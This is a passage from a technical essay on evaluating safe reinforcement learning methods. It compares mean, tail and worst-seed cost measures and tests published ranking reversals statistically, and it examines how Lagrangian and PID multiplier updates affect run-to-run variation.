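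$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a,\, b).$$

For A the two limits coincide, at nine runs.

This also limits what dominance on each measure can establish. If a judge scores a run by adding a value for its return to a penalty for its cost, the two curves are enough. But a user who discards unsafe policies gets nothing from their returns, however high, so that user also needs to know which return and cost came from the same run.

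Joint requirements again force a choice, this time of the minimum return. With a minimum of 15, nine of A's runs pass and six of B's do. With a minimum of 20, six runs of each method pass, and with a minimum of 21, two of A's runs pass and five of B's do. A supporter of whole distributions would respond by adding a curve that shows, for every $\tau$, the share of runs that stay within the budget and have a return of at least $\tau$. A scatter plot of return against cost, with one point per run, would also work.

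### Scores that combine return and safety

Several recent papers combine return and safety in their scores, though usually for episodes or averages rather than runs. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution, and switches from seeking reward to reducing cost when the two differ too much. The paper reports two figures over six seeds. "Tail feasibility" is the share of episodes within the budget during the last 20% of training, so "tail" refers to the end of training, not to the worst outcomes. "Feasible return" is the average return of the episodes that stay within the budget.

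The results on PointGoal1 are below. The last column is the product of the other two. If both figures cover the same episodes, this product is the average return when every episode over budget counts as zero.

| Method | Episodes within budget | Feasible return | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 25.8% | 19.21 | 5.0 |
| Saute | 56.3% | 14.26 | 8.0 |
| Simmer | 85.8% | 12.33 | 10.6 |
| SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.77 | 9.6 |
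| EVO | 98.8% | 3.68 | 3.6 |

Feasible return by itself ranks these methods almost in reverse order of safety. CPO comes first because the score excludes the three quarters of its episodes that broke the limit. A method could raise its feasible return by exceeding the budget whenever an episode was going badly. The product is harder to exploit, and it ranks Simmer, a variant of Saute that changes the safety budget during training, slightly ahead of SteinGate.

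Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently has higher feasible returns than Saute and Simmer. Their figures support this on the two tasks where a robot circles an area, but on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, Saute and Simmer have higher feasible returns while SteinGate has higher feasibility. The case for SteinGate on those tasks depends on considering both measures together. On CarGoal1, the product of the two is 12.6 for SteinGate and 10.9 for Simmer.

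Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, build the zero into the score itself. They aim at settings where any cost at all is a failure. For $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$ and costs $C_i$, they define

$$\text{safety probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0], \qquad \text{safe reward} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i = 0].$$

Wagner and colleagues' results for a simulated swimmer with a speed limit show why it matters to pair each episode's return with its cost. TRPO-Lagrangian had an average return of 21 and a safety probability of 0.33. If safe and unsafe episodes had earned about the same, its safe reward would have been about 7, but it was only 1.3. Its safe episodes therefore had an average return of about 4 (1.3/0.33), and its unsafe ones about 29. The policies hardly ever swam and kept to the limit in the same episode. Their own method, SB-TRPO,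 had an average return of 49 and a safe reward of 48, with 98% of episodes free of cost.

Safe reward counts an unsafe episode as zero, which improves the score if the episode's return is negative. Returns are negative on several navigation tasks where a robot loses reward by moving away from its goal. On a box-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian had a safe reward of −0.29 even though its average return was −0.47. Wagner and colleagues limit this problem by not marking a method as best if its safe reward is negative or its safety probability is below 50%. On Point Goal, the second rule excludes FOCOPS, which has a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (2.2 versus 1.6) but is safe in only 34% of episodes.

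These are pooled scores, so they cannot show whether a few runs account for most of the unsafe episodes. The paper's standard deviations cannot show this either. Wagner and colleagues describe them as variation across five seeds, but CPO's cost on a circling task is $0.98 \pm 6.63$. That standard deviation is nearly seven times the mean, and with five runs it could be at most $\sqrt{5}$ (about 2.24) times the mean. The deviations must therefore cover many more values than one per seed.

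### Wins on CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues combine return and cost at the level of whole tasks. Their CRAX benchmark has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, and they run each method ten times in each of these 24 settings. A method counts as safe in a setting if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest average return wins that setting.

| Method | Wins | Settings where safe |
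|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, with no constraint | 2 | 12% |

P3O, which raises its penalty on cost while a policy exceeds the cost limit, has the most wins, but it violates the constraint in more than a quarter of settings. PPO-Lagrangian is safe almost everywhere but rarely wins. Showing wins and safety in separate columns is better than a single ranking because readers can see that the two methods suit different users.

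The counts can still mislead. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian because its fastest policies happened to stay under the limit in two settings. One of P3O's wins comes from the hardest level of a task in which a six-legged robot must walk without letting certain feet touch the ground. P3O's average return there was 0.1, compared with 15.6 for unconstrained PPO. Four other safe methods had a return of 0.0, so P3O won even though its robot barely walked. All five methods were also counted as safe in that setting.

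In the easiest version of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the highest return of any method, 37.2, but its average cost was 25.1. It lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which had a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the typical uncertainty on this task is about 5% of the mean with ten seeds. That would be more than one unit of cost, so a difference of 0.2 should not decide the winner.

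A more basic problem is that these scores pair an average return with an average cost. Agarwal and colleagues advise against curves that show the share of tasks on which a method's average passes a given threshold, and the share of safe settings is one point on such a curve. They prefer to count runs, partly because a curve based on averages is a biased estimate. Under the CRAX rules, A and B would both be safe and would tie for the win because their averages are identical. To separate them, a benchmark would have to check each run against both the return and cost requirements, then count the runs that meet both.

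### Cars that hardly move

Even a complete set of return and cost curves can mislead if neither return nor cost measures whether the policy completes its task. Tetteh and Fleming's driving study is a good example because it also publishes the mean cost of every run. They used the simulator MetaDrive at three levels, from light traffic on a small map (Easy) to dense traffic on a large one (Hard), and trained each method with 3 seeds on Easy, 5 on Medium and 10 on Hard. They then ran every final policy for 50 episodes.

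The study compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version that adds a small reward bonus when the view of the road resembles a written description of good driving. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, scores the resemblance. These scores also enter the multiplier update, but Tetteh and Fleming found that this had a negligible effect, so the bonus is the main difference between the methods.

On Hard, the share of catastrophic episodes fell from 31.6% with PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4% with the bonus. The 95% interval for the reduction, from a bootstrap over seeds, is 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points. On Medium there was no detectable change (26.0% and 28.0%), and on Easy the bonus raised the share from 14.0% to 32.7%.

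The costs of the individual runs make the result on Hard look even stronger. When the runs are sorted by cost, each of the ten with the bonus has a lower cost than the corresponding run without it, so the new method has first-order dominance on cost in this sample. Yet all twenty policies exceed the budget of 25, with mean costs from 27.1 to 356.6. On Medium, the cumulative distribution curves for cost cross, so neither method dominates. PPO-Lagrangian has the only run in the whole comparison that meets the budget, with a cost of 17.0, but also the highest-cost run on that level, at 254.9.

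Tetteh and Fleming also found that, with the bonus, 28.6% of the episodes on Hard had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. They interpret these episodes as inactive driving and suggest that it may explain part of the improvement. They report that the episodes are concentrated in two of the ten seeds. However, 28.6% of the 500 episodes is 143, and two seeds account for only 100 episodes, so at least 43 of the inactive ones must have come from other seeds.

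The inactive episodes had no cost, so none was catastrophic. Leaving them out raises the catastrophe rate to 27.2% with the bonus (97 of 357 episodes) and 33.3% without it (158 of 474), which shrinks the gap from 12.2 percentage points to about 6. This rough calculation suggests that about half of the apparent gain could come from cars that avoided crashes by doing very little. It may overcorrect, because a car that stops only when the road ahead is dangerous is driving well.

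Adding return to the comparison would not have exposed the problem. The average return on Hard was −653 without the bonus and −468 with it, so a car that stays put and gets a return of roughly zero beats the average on both return and cost. Across all 36 runs, the correlation between mean return and mean cost was −0.995, so the return curve adds almost no information to the cost curve. A useful joint criterion for this task would need a separate measure of progress, such as the distance driven along the route.

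Tetteh and Fleming recorded distance on a second task, a race track with seven stages. None of the policies completed a stage in 1,000 test episodes. Across six groups of policies, average cost rose with the distance covered (a correlation of 0.98), although two of the groups account for much of that relationship. They concluded that lower cost on the track was largely due to less movement, and they declined to count it as evidence of safer driving.

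## Whether tail measures change which method ranks first

If the training method with the lowest average cost also has the mildest tail, a tail measure adds a warning about its worst runs but doesn't change which method to choose.

People who say that averages rank methods wrongly could mean one of three things. They could mean that sorting methods by mean cost and by tail cost gives different orders. They could mean that methods with equal averages have unequal tails, as A and B do, so that the tail breaks a tie. Or they could mean that the change of order is larger than noise and would reappear if someone trained every method again with new seeds. A published table can show that two orders differ, but it is much harder to show that the difference would reappear, because a change of order depends on two comparisons and either could be due to chance.

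### When the two orders can differ

Mean cost already includes the tail. If $r$ is the average cost of the other 90% of episodes, then

$$\text{mean cost} = 0.1 \times \text{CVaR}_{0.1} + 0.9 \times r.$$

A method whose tail cost is 90 units higher than another's can have the lower mean only if its $r$ is more than 10 units lower. So the mean and the tail cost rank two methods differently when one has almost no cost in most episodes but a very high cost in a few, and the other has a moderate cost throughout.

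Tetteh and Fleming's navigation results include both kinds. The $r$ column below is calculated from their other figures, and the methods for each task are listed in order of mean cost.

| Task and method | Return | Mean cost | $r$ | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1: CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 6 | 139 |
| PointGoal1: TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 40 | 110 |
| PointGoal1: SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 40 | 116 |
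| PointGoal1: FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 43 | 134 |
| PointGoal1: PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 36 | 229 |
| PointGoal2: SAC-Lagrangian | −0.2 | 55 | 8 | 475 |
| PointGoal2: OQ-SAC | 4.6 | 58 | 25 | 358 |
| PointGoal2: TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 58 | 350 |
| PointGoal2: PPO-Lagrangian | 5.5 | 90 | 67 | 297 |

On PointGoal1, CPO has the lowest mean cost but only the fourth-lowest tail cost, while the other four methods rank in the same order on both measures. TRPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian and FOCOPS have nearly equal returns and similar mean costs, so they are the closest real counterpart to A and B. Their tail costs are also similar and give the same ranking as their mean costs.

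On PointGoal2, ranking the four methods by tail cost exactly reverses their ranking by mean cost. About 86% of SAC-Lagrangian's total cost falls in the worst 10% of its episodes, compared with a third of PPO-Lagrangian's. But all four methods have a mean cost more than double the budget of 25, so none is acceptable, whichever ranks first.

Tetteh and Fleming compare OQ-SAC, SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on eight tasks, which gives 24 pairs of methods. Mean cost and tail rank 18 of the pairs in the same order and six in the opposite order. The top-ranked method changes on two tasks, PointGoal2 and PointButton1. On PointButton1, SAC-Lagrangian leads by mean cost (45, compared with 71 for PPO-Lagrangian), and PPO-Lagrangian leads by tail (242, compared with 245). FOCOPS has a mean of 86 and a tail of 246 on the same task. These three tails are nearly equal despite the large differences in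 mean cost, so the reversal is small.

The running tasks offer little support for the claim. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC ranks first with zero cost by both measures. SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian swap second and third place, but their mean costs of 308 and 548 are over 12 and 21 times the budget, so the mean is enough to reject both. On Hopper, Ant and Walker2d, the mean and tail measures rank the methods in the same order.

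In all five disagreements on navigation tasks, the method with the lower mean cost and the worse tail also has the lower return. This fits the earlier description of a robot that hardly moves, and so usually incurs no cost, but occasionally stops inside a hazard and stays there. A user who looked at return as well as mean cost would often have had a reason to avoid that method even without a tail measure.

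A case in the WCSAC experiment is more worrying because the policies were useful. SAC-Lagrangian had a lower mean cost than unconstrained SAC but a far worse tail, so judged by the tail, adding the constraint made the method more dangerous. WCSAC still ranked first by both measures, because its mean cost cannot have exceeded its tail cost, which was about equal to SAC-Lagrangian's mean. With only three runs pooled per method, a single bad run could have supplied all 30 of SAC-Lagrangian's worst episodes.

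### Testing the PointGoal2 reversal

The largest disagreement in the eight-task comparison is between SAC-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal2. Their tail costs are $475 \pm 111$ and $297 \pm 47$ over three seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different variances, divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

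The formula uses sample standard deviations, but Tetteh and Fleming report population standard deviations. Multiplying each by $\sqrt{3/2}$ converts them to 136 and 58. The standard error is then 85, and $t$ is 178/85, or about 2.1.

In a large sample, a $t$ of 2.1 would be just significant at the 5% level. Here the test has only about 2.7 degrees of freedom, because six runs estimate the variances poorly, so $t$ would have to reach about 3.4. The two-sided p-value is roughly 0.14. The 95% interval for the difference in tails runs from about −110 to 470, so SAC-Lagrangian could still have the better tail.

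A permutation test doesn't assume normality, but its one-sided p-value here can't be lower than 1/20, because there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. Tetteh and Fleming point out the same limit for three-seed comparisons in their driving study. The test reaches 1/20 only if all three SAC-Lagrangian runs have worse tails than all three PPO-Lagrangian runs. The published figures are not precise enough to show whether they do, since the bounds for three runs put SAC-Lagrangian's best tail between 318 and 397 and PPO-Lagrangian's worst between 330 and 363. If the groups overlap, the p-value is at least 1/10.

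The other disagreements are weaker still. In each cell below, the first number is mean cost and the second is tail cost.

| Task | Better by mean cost | Better by tail | $t$ for the tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian (55; 475) | PPO-Lagrangian (90; 297) | 2.1 |
| CarButton1 | OQ-SAC (88; 468) | PPO-Lagrangian (143; 419) | 1.8 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian (55; 475) | OQ-SAC (58; 358) | 1.4 |
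| PointGoal2 | OQ-SAC (58; 358) | PPO-Lagrangian (90; 297) | 1.2 |
| PointButton1 | SAC-Lagrangian (45; 245) | PPO-Lagrangian (71; 242) | 0.05 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian (308; 597) | PPO-Lagrangian (548; 581) | 0.05 |

The test finds a tail difference significant at the 5% level in two of the 24 pairs. These are OQ-SAC against PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah and SAC-Lagrangian against PPO-Lagrangian on PointPush1. In both pairs, mean cost ranks the methods in the same order as the tail does. Even these two results are weak evidence, since chance alone would produce about one or two significant results in 24 tests.

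These tests also cover only the tail costs. A real reversal also requires SAC-Lagrangian to have the lower true mean cost on PointGoal2, and Tetteh and Fleming report no deviations for mean cost with which to test this. Choosing this comparison adds a further bias, because it stands out for having the most striking reversal of the eight tasks. The reversal may still be real, but three seeds are too few to tell.

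### Winners under a budget

Ranking methods by cost alone is odd, since a robot that never moves might come first. The CRAX rule picks the method with the highest return among those within budget, so a tail measure can change the winner only by putting the original winner over budget.

The same rule can be applied to Tetteh and Fleming's eight tasks and PointGoal1, first with mean cost and then with CVaR averaged over seeds. Under both measures, OQ-SAC wins on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, SAC-Lagrangian wins on Ant, and no method qualifies on PointGoal2, PointButton1 or CarButton1. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, no method qualifies under CVaR, but the winners under mean cost are CPO, with a return of 2.9, and SAC-Lagrangian, with a return of about zero. Switching to CVaR therefore doesn't replace one winner with another on any of the nine tasks.

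Requiring a safe tail on every seed changes the winner on one task, Walker2d, where SAC-Lagrangian replaces OQ-SAC because OQ-SAC narrowly fails on one of its five seeds. The two methods' returns overlap widely, at $1{,}617 \pm 949$ for OQ-SAC and $1{,}273 \pm 1{,}175$ for SAC-Lagrangian.

In these results, the tail measure mostly changes whether a method is judged acceptable, not how it ranks. When no method wins under the tail rule, a buyer would find that useful to know, even though it doesn't show which method is better.

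### Orders by worst seed

Ranking methods by their worst seed requires the cost of every run. The Safety-Gymnasium tables do not report per-run costs, and safe-RL papers that do are hard to find.

In Tetteh and Fleming's driving study, mean cost and worst-seed cost rank PPO-Lagrangian with and without the CLIP bonus the same way on all three MetaDrive levels, and on a separate task where a car must reach a goal among puddles. On the hardest MetaDrive level, the version with the bonus has a mean cost of 105 and a worst-seed cost of 243, compared with 150 and 357 without it. The only conflict is between mean cost and another tail measure, the share of catastrophic episodes. On the middle level, the bonus lowers mean cost from 176 to 130 but very slightly raises that share.

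On the race track, six groups of trained policies also rank in the same order by mean cost and by worst seed. Three of the groups have mean costs within the budget (15.7, 21.6 and 22.6), but each contains a run that exceeds it (25.7, 27.5 and 29.7), so they fail when judged by worst seed.

A different set of figures from the same track does produce a reversal. Tetteh and Fleming list the cost of each run at the end of training for 12 methods. These are the four with the lowest means, all of which add some form of CLIP bonus to the reward:

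| Method | Costs of the three runs | Mean | Worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with weighted bonus | 23.2, 24.1, 44.2 | 30.5 | 44.2 |
| CPO-Decoupled | 15.4, 38.6, 38.7 | 30.9 | 38.7 |
| CPO-Coupled | 28.3, 30.4, 38.4 | 32.4 | 38.4 |
| CPO-CLG | 25.6, 38.0, 38.1 | 33.9 | 38.1 |

Ranking the methods by worst seed exactly reverses their ranking by mean. The exact reversal doesn't mean much, because the worst seeds of the three CPO variants are within 0.6 of one another. A count of runs within the budget would favour PPO-Lagrangian with the bonus, which has two such runs, while CPO-CLG, which ranks first by worst seed, has none.

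A permutation test comparing the worst seed of PPO-Lagrangian with the bonus to that of CPO-CLG gives a p-value of 0.5. The test reassigns runs to the two methods at random, so each has an even chance of receiving the run with a cost of 44.2. Whichever method receives it will have the higher worst-seed cost, by at least the observed gap.

The order did not hold in testing, either. The costs in the table come from the last 100 training episodes, when policies still choose actions partly at random. Tetteh and Fleming later ran each trained policy for 50 episodes without that randomness. PPO-Lagrangian with the bonus then had a mean cost of 36.8 and a worst seed of 50.1. CPO-CLG had ranked first by worst seed in training, but in testing it did worse on both measures. Its mean was $55.9 \pm 26.5$, which implies a worst seed of at least 74.

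*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also publishes results for each of three seeds. It studies models that adapt to a new task from recent experience, without further weight updates. The seeds of its two methods, A-Lag and Safe AD, are paired. In the CarGoal and Ant environments, A-Lag has the lower cost in all three pairs, so it ranks first by both mean and worst seed. In the other environments, A-Lag has the lower cost in two of the three pairs, and the pair counts alone don't determine which method ranks first by worst seed.

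How often a tail measure changes the order also depends on the average it replaces. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) reports both the mean and the interquartile mean (IQM) of reward for 13 methods in a simple one-room environment:

| Method | Mean reward | IQM |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDSR | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| CPO | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| PDO | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| OnCRPO | −1.4 | 0.8 |

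SafeDSR ranks above PDO, OnCRPO and CPO by mean but below them by interquartile mean (IQM). The printed means and standard deviations for PDO and OnCRPO are each consistent with eight results near 0.8 and two at −10. CPO's are consistent with nine near 0.7 and one at −10. With ten results, the IQM drops the two lowest, so it ignores these failures. Here the mean agrees with the tail measures and the IQM does not. Researchers who adopt the IQM should therefore expect it to conflict with tail measures more often than the mean would.

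### Typical and unlucky runs without a safety constraint

Studies of ordinary reinforcement learning have many more runs, although they measure only return. Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks. SAC and TD3, a related algorithm, had the best median performance and were about equal. Overall, SAC was better than TD3 on every measure of reliability during training, although its runs varied slightly more than TD3's on HalfCheetah. After training, both algorithms ranked relatively poorly for the reliability of their policies from episode to episode, despite having the best medians.

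On 60 Atari games, with five runs per game, Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN. IQN did better on many of the reliability measures, though only some of those differences were statistically significant.

Chan and colleagues normalise scores by each algorithm's own performance range, so these rankings do not quite show that IQN's worst runs scored higher than Rainbow's. Suppose one algorithm starts at zero and reaches 100 in its good runs and 60 in its bad ones, while another also starts at zero but reaches 50 and 45. The second ranks as more reliable because its normalised tail is higher (0.9 compared with 0.6), even though its bad runs score lower than the first's.

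Tanaka and Mahmood avoid this problem by putting every algorithm on the same scale. They compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 on 48 control tasks, with 100 runs per task. TD-MPC learns a model of its environment and plans with it. The figures are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over tasks. The percentile range covers only 21 of these tasks.

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC | TD-MPC2 |
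|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, all of training | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 | 40.7 |
| 5th percentile, all of training | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range, all of training | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| Median, last 100,000 steps | 30.5 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| 5th percentile, last 100,000 steps | 21.1 | 25.9 | 41.6 | 38.7 |

TD-MPC2 has the highest median and TD-MPC the highest 5th percentile, so which ranks first depends on whether the user cares about a typical run or an unlucky one. PPO and SAC also swap order between the two measures when the score covers all of training. At the end of training, SAC leads PPO on both measures, and only TD-MPC2 and TD-MPC still swap. The comparison between PPO and SAC is uneven because PPO trained for ten million steps and SAC for one million.

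The TD-MPC reversal is probably larger than seed noise. Over all of training the two algorithms have means of 39.2 and 40.0, with average standard deviations of 4.0 and 6.3 within a task. With 100 runs on each of 48 tasks, the standard error of the difference in means is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4.0^2 + 6.3^2}{100 \times 48}} \approx 0.11,$$

and a 5th percentile is about twice as uncertain as a mean when scores are roughly normal. The observed differences, 0.8 in one direction and 1.1 in the other, are several times their standard errors. The scores are often far from normal, but the errors could be twice as large and both differences would still stand out. This is the best available evidence that a change in first place can be real. The stakes are small, though, at about one point on a scale of 100 in each direction over all of training, rising to between 1.6 and 2.9 points at the end.

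When one algorithm is far ahead, changing the percentile will not change the order. In the same study's averages over five Atari games, Rainbow's 5th percentile (48.8) is well above the 95th percentile of the older algorithm DQN (28.4).

### A test for reversals

Chan and colleagues put confidence intervals on their rankings by resampling whole runs and ranking the algorithms again each time. With one addition, the same procedure can test a reversal directly:

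1. Before looking at the results, choose the average, the tail measure and its level.
2. For each method, draw a bootstrap resample of its runs, keeping each run's return, cost and test episodes together.
3. From this one resample, rank the methods by the average and again by the tail measure.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the two rankings have different methods in first place, and which methods those are.

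The rankings by mean and by tail have to come from the same resample because both measures use the same runs. A resample that includes a bad run twice, for example, raises both. Testing each measure separately can also mislead. If two methods differ significantly in their tails but not in their means, their order by mean is unknown, so the result doesn't show that the ranking reversed.

It matters which method wins on each measure, because noisy rankings will often disagree by chance. To support the claim that X is better on average and Y is better in the tail, a researcher should check that both are true together in a high share of resamples, such as 95%.

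For two methods with three runs each, there are only $27 \times 27 = 729$ equally likely resamples, few enough to count in full. For the end-of-training costs of PPO-Lagrangian with the bonus and CPO-CLG, the result is:

| Outcome | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian with bonus better by mean, CPO-CLG by worst seed | 39.5% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with bonus better on both | 29.6% |
| CPO-CLG better on both | 30.9% |

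The published reversal is the most common outcome but appears in well under half of the resamples. A researcher could not tell from these six runs whether the ranking reverses, or which method is better.

Tanaka and Mahmood have released their data, so anyone can run this test on TD-MPC and TD-MPC2. Testing the PointGoal2 reversal would require the mean cost and CVaR of each run, which Tetteh and Fleming do not report for their navigation tasks.

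## Whether bad seeds belong to the method or to its tuning

If a researcher shows that one method's worst runs are worse than another's, the first method's designers can object that the researcher chose a poor learning rate or stopped training too early, so the tail score reflects those settings rather than the method. The researcher may reply that the method's rule for updating the multiplier would produce bad runs under any settings.

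Settings alone cannot explain why one run fails and another succeeds, because all the runs in a batch share them. They can only change how often runs fail, and how badly. Write $T(h)$ for a method's seed tail with settings $h$, measured for example by the CVaR of cost across runs. A paper that uses default settings $h_0$ reports

$$T(h_0) = \min_h T(h) + \bigl(T(h_0) - \min_h T(h)\bigr).$$

The first term belongs to the method because it remains even with the best tuning, while better settings would remove the second. The two sides disagree about which term is larger.

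### How early luck can last

In PPO-Lagrangian, the multiplier could turn a chance event into a bad policy. It usually starts near zero and changes once per epoch, after the policy has collected a batch of episodes. With a budget of 25 and a step size of $\eta = 0.001$, the multiplier rises to 0.08 over the first five epochs if a run's mean cost is 41 in each, and to 0.67 if it is 158.

The first run keeps learning with almost no penalty on cost, so it may settle into fast, dangerous driving. It explores less as training continues, which makes this behavior harder to change, and training may end before the multiplier grows large enough to correct it. In the second run, the penalty outweighs the reward, and the policy may learn to do very little. The multiplier falls only once cost is below the budget. By then the policy may no longer visit the states where it could learn to earn reward, so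 its return stays low.

If this is what happens, tuning could fix it, through a better starting value, a different step size or longer training.

### Five seeds in heavy traffic

In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give this explanation for their scattered results on the hardest MetaDrive level. They trained PPO-Lagrangian with a CLIP bonus from five seeds in an earlier round of the driving experiments described above, and tested each policy for 20 episodes.

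| Seed | Mean cost, first five epochs | Final multiplier | Catastrophic episodes | Mean cost in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 | 41 | 0.10 | 55% | 337 |
| 42 | 87 | 0.65 | 25% | 47 |
| 123 | 128 | 0.47 | 0% | 13 |
| 2024 | 138 | 0.66 | 30% | 168 |
| 789 | 158 | 0.93 | 45% | 262 |

On their account, seed 456 had an unusually low constraint cost early in training, which left its multiplier too small. Seed 789 had a high early constraint cost, which pushed its multiplier too high, and its return collapsed. The multipliers in the other three runs finished near 0.5 to 0.7, which they consider the natural level. They argue that 50 epochs were too few for the multiplier to recover from an unlucky start. They rule out CLIP as the cause because its average danger score was almost identical in all five runs.

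The rank correlation between early cost and final multiplier is 0.9. Five of the 120 possible orderings of five seeds give a correlation at least that high, so the one-sided p-value is 0.04. This is weak support for a pattern the researchers may have noticed only after seeing the results.

Seed 789 is also a poor example of too high a penalty on cost. Such a penalty should produce a timid policy with few crashes, but this seed's policy had a mean cost of 262. Return and cost are almost perfectly correlated on MetaDrive, so the collapsed return may simply reflect the crashes.

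### Checking the explanation

The paper gives the update in its plain form, with a step size of 0.035. At a cost of 41, one update would add 0.56 to the multiplier. That is enough to reach the supposed natural level in a single epoch, so a multiplier that follows this rule does not need 50 epochs to grow.

In the later driving study, Tetteh and Fleming explain that the software updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the typical size of past ones. If cost stays above the budget, the multiplier rises by about 0.035 per epoch, whether the excess is 16 or 133, so the size of the early cost matters much less than the explanation requires. The multiplier could have risen from 0.10 to 0.5 in about a dozen epochs of steady violation. Since seed 456 finished at 0.10, its training cost was probably near or below the budget for much of the run. Either the policy deteriorated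 late, or it behaved much worse in testing, where the researchers removed the randomness from its actions.

The first paper leaves even the number of epochs unclear. It lists 2,000 steps per epoch, which would make 500 epochs in a million steps. The later study lists 20,000 steps per epoch, which does make 50 epochs.

Tetteh and Fleming tested their explanation by retraining all five seeds with the multiplier starting at 0.5. The overall catastrophe rate fell from 31% to 25%. Three seeds improved, but seed 123 rose from 0% to 30%, and seed 456 stayed at 55%. This time seed 456 finished with a multiplier of 1.57, the highest of all ten runs, so a low multiplier cannot explain its second failure. The rank correlation between early cost and final multiplier fell from 0.9 to 0.3.

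The improvement could easily be luck. If each seed's change were equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, a total improvement at least this large would occur 31% of the time. The six-point gain is also smaller than the 8.2-point gap on this level between two sets of runs in the later study that had matching settings.

Dangerous driving can also cause a high multiplier, because the rule raises the multiplier whenever cost exceeds the budget. Five final values cannot show which caused the other. A better test would save several runs after five epochs, exchange their multipliers and continue training. If early luck acts through the multiplier, each run's outcome should depend on the multiplier it received rather than on its saved policy.

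### Damping the swings

If the fault lies in the update rule, a better rule should help. Because the plain multiplier is a running sum, engineers would call the rule integral control. Stooke and colleagues added two terms to make a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) update. With $\Delta_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ the current excess and $I_k = \max(0, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k)$ the accumulated excess, the multiplier is

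$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))\bigr).$$

The proportional term, with coefficient $K_P$, responds to how far cost currently exceeds the budget. The derivative term, with coefficient $K_D$, raises the Lagrange multiplier while cost is increasing, even if cost is still under the budget. Setting both coefficients to zero gives the plain rule. The table compares the plain rule at $K_I = 0.01$ with a version that adds $K_P = 0.02$, for the same costs and a budget of 25.

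| Epoch | Mean cost | Multiplier, plain rule | Multiplier with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 65 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier peaks in the same epoch as cost instead of afterwards, and then falls, so it is less likely to push cost far below the budget.

Stooke and colleagues tried a wide range of values for $K_I$ on four robot tasks, averaging four runs per value. The proportional term reduced total violations during training on all four tasks whenever $K_I$ was below 0.1. It also made the choice of $K_I$ matter less, which removed some of the need for tuning. A large $K_I$ could suppress the oscillations by itself, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and return fell.

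These swings occur over time within a run, and runs that swing less don't necessarily finish closer together. On the easiest level of the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO with a PID update violated the budget less during training than PPO-Lagrangian did, on every task where either violated it. But its final average cost was within the budget in only 79% of settings, compared with 96% for PPO-Lagrangian. This difference means little, because none of the PID version's five failures had an average cost above 26.5.

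*Saute RL* reports no significant difference between a PID method and TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. On car navigation, the PID method had a lower mean cost during training (13.7 compared with 16.7) but a higher 99% quantile (83 compared with 64).

### No best rule at every limit

Spoor and colleagues compared the plain multiplier update with a PID update and a fixed multiplier. They trained ten seeds of each for 35 million steps on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with two cost limits per task. They chose the fixed multiplier after trying 25 values between 0.1 and 10.

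Among methods whose average cost is within the limit, the plain update has the highest return in seven of the 16 settings, the PID update in six and the fixed multiplier in two. No method meets the limit in the remaining setting. Walker2d is the only task where the same method is best by this measure at both limits. The choice of limit can therefore determine which update rule looks better in a paper that tests only one.

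The fixed multiplier also tests the early-luck explanation, because it does not change with early costs. If the update were the main cause of divergent runs, fixing the multiplier should make their costs vary less. But the standard deviation of cost was lower with the plain update in 11 of the 16 settings. On Hopper with a limit of 400, it was 35 with the plain update and 199 with the fixed multiplier. In four of the five exceptions, the fixed multiplier kept average cost below 5 under a limit of 25, which left little room for variation.

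On these tasks, the update often brings runs closer together by pushing each run's cost towards the same limit. These runs were 35 times as long as the driving runs, and early luck may matter more when training is short.

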